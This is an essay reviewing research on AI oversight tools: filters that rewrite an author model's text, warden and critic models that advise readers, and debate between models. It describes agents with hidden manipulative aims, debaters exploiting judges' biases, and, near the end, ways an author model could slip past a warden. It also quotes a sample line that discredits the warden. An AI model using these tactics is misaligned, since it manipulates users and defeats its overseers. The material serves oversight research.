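Some of these changes may be classification errors. In one example, a customer liked several things about a tablet but was returning it because of its storage. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and the summary, which mentioned the return, as negative. The summary seems fair. Nobody tested whether people made different decisions after reading the summaries than after reading the originals. Summaries also have to leave things out, which a rewriter can avoid.

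Alessa and colleagues also tested 18 ways to reduce the problems they found, and reducing one problem often made another worse. For one Llama model, making negative words less likely reduced framing changes in product reviews only from 14.5% to 13.6%. With that change, the share of summaries that drew noticeably more on the beginning of a review than on the middle rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. Telling the same model to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment slightly increased framing changes, to 15.2%. A summary that favours the beginning of a text could leave out failures that a patch's author mentioned further down.

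Rewriting can make a text more persuasive even when its tone becomes more neutral. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve student essays and other short arguments. In their detailed analysis of one model, Llama 3.1, the rewrites were on average more neutral in tone than the originals but scored higher for persuasiveness. In a blind comparison, two people with a computer science background preferred the rewrite 79% of the time.

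The instructions were to improve the arguments, so this was not a test of a neutral filter, and the persuasiveness scores came from a language model. Still, the result shows that a flat tone is not enough to tell whether a filter has worked. The rewriting also failed to fix at least one weak argument, about self-driving cars being misled into driving down stairs. In essays that already cited sources, it sometimes added invented references, which could easily lead a reviewer to think the essay was more carefully researched.

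*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these effects on people. In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs about three political issues. One of three AI models then wrote an alternative to each paragraph, based on either the writer's own paragraph, a list of their reasons, or just a number showing how much they agreed with a proposal. The writers could edit the alternative until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time.

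About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. They rated writers who had AI assistance as more confident by 7.8 points out of 100 and more extreme by 4.5, and rated their paragraphs as more informative by 23.4. When the model had the writer's full paragraph and was told simply to rewrite it at the same length, readers' ratings changed by an average of 4.8 points across 20 scales, compared with 10.5 when the model had only the number.

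The assistance also made writers harder to tell apart. Those whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed among the most confident gained 2.6. If a filter did the same to technical reports, it could hide an author's doubts even if it kept every result.

In a later experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.4 points further on average than human-written ones. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs where AI assistance had most changed how the writer came across, and practically zero where it had changed this little.

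This experiment doesn't show that wording alone made the paragraphs more persuasive. The model wrote some of them from a list of reasons or a single number, so it had to supply its own arguments, and extra information is one of the most effective ways to persuade people. The researchers also did not randomly assign how much the AI changed each writer's image. Paragraphs that changed the writer's image a lot may have had weaker originals, which would be easier to beat.

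Röttger and colleagues then tried to stop the AI from making writers seem more extreme. A paragraph of instructions to preserve the writer's position had no statistically significant effect. They also generated several versions and chose the one that a trained model predicted would best match the impression the writer's own text would give, which cut the distortion by 55%.

It also removed about 27% of the extra confidence and clarity that AI assistance had given the writers, who now preferred the AI's version to their own 49% of the time, down from 59%. Readers tended to see clear and confident writers as more extreme, so reducing one impression reduced the others. A filter might help reviewers by removing some false confidence, but it could also make technical text harder to follow.

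*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that a model trained on another model's faithful paraphrases can pick up that model's preference, in this case a liking for dolphins. This is not evidence about how paraphrases affect people.

### The missing trial

These studies measured what the filters did to texts, what readers thought of the results, or how political opinions changed. None had people judge technical work with and without a filter, so none measured whether a filter prevents wrong approvals.

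A trial based on the billing example could test such a filter. Programmers would review patches with known faults, each with a flattering or a selective cover note, and researchers would randomly assign reviewers to see either the original note or a filtered one. If the arguments about framing and content are right, the filter should reduce wrong approvals of patches with flattering notes but make little difference for those with selective notes.

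This comparison needs more data than a simple test of whether the filter works. Suppose reviewers approve half the faulty patches without a filter, and the filter cuts this to 40% for flattering notes but has no effect for selective ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the filter's effect depends on the kind of note, the researchers would need about 780 verdicts in each of the four groups. At ten minutes per verdict, all four groups would take about 520 hours of reviewing.

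The trial would also need sound patches, because a filter could prevent wrong approvals simply by making reviewers more reluctant to approve anything. Suppose 30 of every 100 patches are faulty. If the filter reduces wrong approvals from 40% to 30% of these, it prevents three mistakes. If it also increases wrong rejections from 10% to 15% of the 70 sound patches, it causes three or four new ones. Whether the filter is worth using then depends on how much more harm a faulty release does than a delayed one.

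Another group should read notes that a model has polished without trying to make them neutral, so that the researchers can separate the effect of removing persuasion from the effect of making the notes more fluent. The researchers should also tell half the reviewers that a filter is in use, to see whether knowing this makes them less careful.

Even a successful trial would only show how the filter performs on notes from a model whose training didn't involve the filter. If developers later trained the author model on approvals given after filtering, the researchers would have to repeat the trial.

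## Tests of a second model that advises the reader

An *adviser model* leaves the author's text alone and tells the reader what to distrust in it. It can't delete a hedge or reverse a claim, as rewriting filters sometimes do, because the reader still has the original. It can also point out missing information. An adviser that knows the company's policy might attach this to the flattering note about the billing patch:

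> The compliments tell you nothing about the code. Two of the 20 tests fail, and company policy requires all 20 to pass.

It might attach this to the selective note:

> This note gives no results for tests 6 to 20. Ask for them before you decide.

Researchers have tested some advisers that warn people about manipulation and others that help people judge whether an answer is correct.

### A warden that watches the conversation

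In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions, each while talking to a different AI agent. Two of the agents were honest, and two were adversaries with a hidden goal. One group of participants also had a *warden*, a second model that read the conversation and could send the participant a short private warning after each of the agent's messages. The warden couldn't block those messages or see the agent's private reasoning. It was also a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) than the adversary (Gemini 3 Flash).

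The adversaries got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, a drop of 35.0 percentage points. Some participants would probably have made the bad choice without any manipulation, so the first figure overstates the adversaries' influence, but the comparison between the two groups is still fair. The effect varied by scenario:

| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Drop in its success with a warden |
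|---|---|---|
| Investment | A worse fund that earns the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy with a worse expected payoff | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points |

The hiring result was not statistically significant. Each scenario had only about 30 adversarial conversations with a warden and 30 without, so part of the difference between scenarios may be chance. But hiring may also be harder for a warden, because a slanted comparison of two candidates can look much like a fair one, while a request for someone's entire home directory to build a simple website is obviously suspicious. Reviewing a research report is probably closer to the hiring task.

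The warden also made people more suspicious of honest agents. When the agent was honest, participants made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment scenario, it warned one participant that an adversary was pushing a fund called Harbor when Anchor had the higher expected value. It warned another participant, whose agent was honest, that the agent kept emphasising Anchor.

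Not all of the lost decisions were mistakes. Participants who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered a sensible, narrower alternative, such as uploading the file it needed. In the board pitch, the warden moved people who had an honest agent towards the better option.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios and seven model families, with language models playing every part. In the main comparison, the adversary was the strongest model in its family and the target was the weakest. Adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden no more capable than the target lowered this to 13.5%, which was most of the reduction that even the most capable warden achieved. The rate was 12.8% with a mid-sized warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary.

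This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise strong models with weaker, more trustworthy ones. But the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulation to compare wardens, not to predict human behaviour. Just telling the simulated targets to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. The study with people didn't include a group that was only told to be sceptical, so it can't separate the effect of the warnings' content from the effect of being reminded to be careful.

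### When the warnings are worth their cost

A warden is useful if the manipulation it prevents costs more than the good decisions it spoils. Suppose that a share p of conversations is adversarial, and that a manipulated decision does k times as much harm as a good decision lost to a false alarm. Using the results from the 120 participants, the warden is worth having when:

35.0 · k · p > 8.6 · (1 − p)

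This gives a break-even point of:

p = 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0k)

If both kinds of error are equally bad, k is 1 and the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of conversations are adversarial. If being manipulated is ten times as bad as the other error, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

In 1,000 conversations of which 50 are adversarial, the warden would prevent 17 or 18 manipulated decisions and spoil about 82 good ones. That is a bad trade-off when the user is choosing between two similar investment funds, but it could be a very good one when the adversary wants access to a company's files and a false alarm only means that the user has to share a document by hand.

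The thresholds are rough because each group had only about 120 honest conversations. False alarms could plausibly reduce honest agents' success by anywhere from nothing to nearly 20 points. In the simulations, wardens reduced honest agents' success by 14.8 points and adversaries' success by 22.3 points. Those figures would raise the thresholds to about 40% if a false alarm and a manipulation do equal harm, and to about 6% if a manipulation does ten times as much.

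The calculation also assumes that every agent is either honest and helpful or deliberately manipulative. A model trained on reviewers' approval may be neither, because it might have no hidden goal in a conversation but still tend to sound more certain than it should. Nobody has measured how well a warden handles this tendency, though it is probably a more common problem in everyday review than deliberate manipulation.

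### Warnings written with inside knowledge

A larger experiment found an even bigger effect, but under conditions a real adviser would rarely have. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask an AI agent for advice on a personal topic such as managing money. The agent always had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging the person towards risky financial decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100.

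Half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the agent's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might affect them and which hidden aim it might serve.

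The agent moved people's beliefs towards its aim by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Participants with DISARM also trusted the agent's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 without it. The interface gave them no advice on how to respond. They continued the conversation without pushback in about 40% of their messages and questioned the agent's motives in fewer than 5%.

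However, DISARM did not have to detect the manipulation. Before each reply, the agent wrote a plan naming its tactic and aim, and the interface took its tags from that plan. Smith and colleagues call this an oracle design, and chose it to study the effect of warnings separately from the accuracy of a detector. They had tried to identify the tactics from the text alone with a language model, but failed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's labels agreed with those of two researchers at 0.01 to 0.11. The two researchers agreed with each other only at 0.35 to 0.49, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

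The experiment also had only one agent, which was manipulative, so a participant who became suspicious of everything would have done well. A notice that a chatbot could be manipulative might make people reject good advice too, and without measuring that harm, we can't work out when DISARM would do more good than harm. The 78% is best read as an estimate of what an adviser could achieve if it always knew what the agent was trying to do.

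### Advice on whether an answer is correct

Warnings about manipulation don't help when a model is wrong without being manipulative. The reader then needs help with the substance, and an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that just talking with a model could provide it. People who talked to a language model answered difficult exam questions better than people or the model did alone, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that questioning the model closely had helped.

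Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found a simpler explanation. On factual questions, participants who got the answer right had sent fewer messages to the model (4.5 on average) than those who got it wrong (5.6). Participants did best when they sent none. This would make sense if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

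That strategy can produce a team that scores well without anyone catching a mistake by the model. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Together they will get 30% + 70% × 0.75, or 82.5%, which is more than either would get alone. If the model improves to 95%, the pair will get 96.5%, and the person's contribution will fall from 7.5 points to 1.5. The person adds nothing on questions that only the model can answer.

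Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that cross-examination is useless. On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, the researchers found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

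The first experiment had 192 participants, who each talked to a model about four questions. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each of the two possible answers. Participants who read the arguments got 73% of answers right, and those who didn't got 69%. The planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments, and neither group did better than the model alone.

Reading the arguments for both sides did make participants more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, according to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025). The difference was highly significant, but the analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned it in advance. Participants who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general. After the conversation, the odds they gave that the model was right had typically risen about threefold, compared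 with fivefold for other participants.

So two-sided arguments may work partly by making people trust the model less in general. That helps when the model is wrong but can do harm when it is right, much as the warden's false alarms did. Participants who read the arguments also gave slightly less accurate probabilities than those who didn't, with a Brier score (a standard measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.376 compared with 0.329.

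Some participants caught mistakes by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had got the question wrong when asked directly. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. But in 40, the participant got contradictory statements from the model, combined several of its replies to work out the answer, or both.

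### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second experiment was more like real review. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, each of whom assessed GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, the freelancers read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. GPT-4 was therefore both the author and the *critic model*, a model that helps people look for faults in a piece of work.

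The guidance didn't help. Freelancers who received it got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%. In the first of two recruitment waves, the group with guidance did significantly worse.

Checking an answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as a sign that it was correct. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

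The quality of the guidance may explain part of this. Where GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A freelancer who followed the other suggestions could spend 20 minutes confirming true but irrelevant facts and become more convinced of a false conclusion.

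A modern model would probably write better guidance, and expert reviewers would probably make better use of it. Critic models may also do better where a fault is easy to confirm. For example, a reviewer can test a critic's claim that a billing patch fails when a refund exceeds the original charge, but has no such quick check for advice on contract law.

### Debate between two models

Proponents of debate hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws. Each debater advises the reader about the other's argument, so the reader doesn't have to trust either of them.

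*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes early experiments in which people debated questions about long reading passages for one or two turns. These debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Later studies with stronger human debaters had better results. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, language models debated each other, and human judges reached 88% accuracy on questions they would otherwise have struggled with.

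Recent studies have tested harder topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4% to 10% more accurately with debate than with a single AI adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about scientific and technological discoveries that called for expert knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, and less confident judges gained more. Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was far from statistically significant.

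Researchers disagree about what debate should be compared with. Several experiments compared it with a single consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A judge who always believes this consultant scores 50%, which is easy to improve on. But a real model usually gives its best answer, and Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare debate with that instead. They knew of no published test with human judges in which a method of this kind had beaten a leading model's own answer.

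The baseline used to judge debate matters more as models improve. Judges who are right 88% of the time after a debate do better than a coin toss, but they would do better still by accepting every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time. A defender of debate can reply that its purpose is to protect against a model that lies on the few questions that matter most. Accepting every answer offers no protection on those questions, however accurate the model is on average. Experiments would have to measure performance on them separately, as Recchia and colleagues did for the questions their model got wrong.

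Judges will also need more help as the models they oversee become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight methods, set up as games between an overseer and a stronger model. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen model grew stronger.

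### Arguments too long to check

Debate depends on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge. If the argument is long, both the debater and the judge may fail to find the flaw. Suppose a model argues in 200 steps that a new system is safe, and each step is 99.5% likely to be sound. Any step the judge examines will almost certainly look fine, but the chance that all 200 are sound is only 37%.

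An honest debater may be confident that an opponent's conclusion is wrong without knowing which step of the argument is mistaken. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found a mistake, a dishonest debater can win with long, tangled arguments. But if the judge rejects long arguments whenever an opponent claims they contain an unidentified mistake, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth takes a long time to explain. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

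This problem would not arise for the billing patch, because the honest debater can point to test 14. It is much more serious for the alignment research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where nobody can run a test that settles whether a safety assessment is right.

### Debaters who exploit the judge's biases

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge, which does not always help the judge find the truth. They propose that models work together to resolve their disagreement instead.

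An October 2026 experiment shows how a debater might exploit that incentive. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge a debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story and earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a known bias by making its speeches longer, adding jargon, using fallacious reasoning or taking advantage of the judge's tendency to anchor on early information. Each technique sometimes helped the true accusation and sometimes the false one. Taken together, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was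 statistically significant.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used such a technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. An adviser that pointed out the technique might therefore help readers resist it. But the difference may have arisen because people who already disagreed with a speaker were quicker to call the speaker biased.

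The design may exaggerate the danger because the researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were in the original debate. The opponent therefore had no chance to answer the manipulation, though debate is supposed to provide one. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Some of the techniques changed more than the wording, since the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason.

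Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the true accusation always came first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so another possible explanation is that the stories where it came first were easier. If the two groups were about the same size, the judges' overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, though the judges who cited physical evidence may already have been better at solving mysteries.

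The 8.6-point shift matters more here than it would for judges who were usually right by a wide margin, because these judges were close to evenly split. The shift is also a systematic error, and the debate protocol that lets one side overwrite some of the human's answers would tolerate such errors only if they were rare.

### Authors that learn to get past the adviser

None of these experiments trained an author against an adviser. In the warden study, the adversaries had instructions to pursue a hidden goal, but they couldn't see the warden's notes or learn from them. A developer who trained a model on the decisions people made after reading the warnings would reward whatever persuasion the warden missed. The same risk applies to a rewriting filter and to Wei and colleagues' auditor.

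An author could evade a warden by trial and error, without further training. Suppose the warden catches 70% of manipulative messages, and the author can test its drafts on a copy of the warden. If the warden's mistakes are independent from draft to draft, an author that tests ten drafts has a 97% chance of finding one that gets through. Keeping the warden secret or changing it often would make this harder.

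An author might also attack the warden's credibility. The dishonest broker could write:

> A safety tool may tell you that I'm pushing this fund. It says that about every recommendation.

This would be persuasive because it is partly true. The more false alarms a warden raises, the easier it is for an adversary to persuade people to ignore it. A useful experiment would be to train an adversary on conversations that include a warden, then measure how well that warden and a new one still protect people.

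### Advisers with the author's blind spots

The advising model has to read the text it judges, so the text can persuade the adviser too, just as bold wording swayed the AI referees of conference papers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that weaker models may also be worse than people at learning from a good counterargument.

This concern remains even though weak wardens succeeded in the simulations. A warden can detect that an agent keeps pushing after the user has said no, even if the warden can't identify the best investment. Detecting that a calm, well-written report relies on the wrong statistical test requires much more knowledge.

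Similar training could give author and adviser the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose an author is wrong on 20% of questions, and an independent adviser misses 30% of its errors. The reader will then get a wrong answer without a warning on 6% of questions. If the adviser shares the gaps behind half of the author's errors, and so misses all of those and 30% of the rest, the figure rises to 13%. Using a model from another company might reduce the overlap, but models trained on much the same text may still share many of their mistakes.

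### Readers who defer to the adviser

Readers can also shift their misplaced trust from the first model to the adviser. Participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, although it had led some of them away from good decisions. To test whether people judge the advice or just obey it, researchers could plant wrong warnings and count how many people follow them.

Silence may be as risky as a wrong warning. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident when they failed to find a contradiction. A reviewer with a warden might likewise take the absence of a warning as a sign that the text is sound, when the warden may only have found no manipulation. For the selective note, a silent adviser could be worse than none. Telling reviewers what the adviser has checked might help, for example:

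> I checked this note for pressure and flattery. I did not run the tests.

An explanation lets readers judge a warning for themselves. A reviewer can check a claim such as "the note gives no results for tests 6 to 20" in a few seconds, but would have to take the adviser's word for "this author is steering you." In the simulations, adversaries succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. But the simulated targets may have followed detailed advice because it contained instructions, and nobody has repeated this comparison with people.

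### Learning from models built to manipulate

Advisers will need better training examples to improve. Davidson, who writes about risks from advanced AI, proposes training detectors on text from models that developers have deliberately made manipulative. The developers would know which texts were manipulative because they built the models. Labels could also include the tactic and hidden aim behind each text, which DISARM's agent recorded before every reply. A detector could learn to predict both from the text alone, which the untrained model in Smith and colleagues' pilot could not do.

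The training set should also include many examples of honest persuasion, or the detector will learn to flag every strong argument. The biggest uncertainty is whether it would detect manipulation that nobody planned, which the probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment failed to detect.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, raises the question of topics without agreed answers. For a billing patch, developers can reward a model for getting people to approve code that fails its tests, and label the results as manipulation. To do the same for a disputed question in ethics or politics, they would first have to decide which side is wrong, and the detector would learn their opinion along with the signs of manipulation.

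Developers could train the detector on questions with known answers and hope that it also works on disputed ones. Some of what it learned should transfer, because invented quotations and false claims of consensus are faults whichever side uses them. But without known answers to the disputed questions, the developers could not measure how well it worked on them. If it flagged one side's arguments more often, they could not tell whether that side was more manipulative or the detector was biased.
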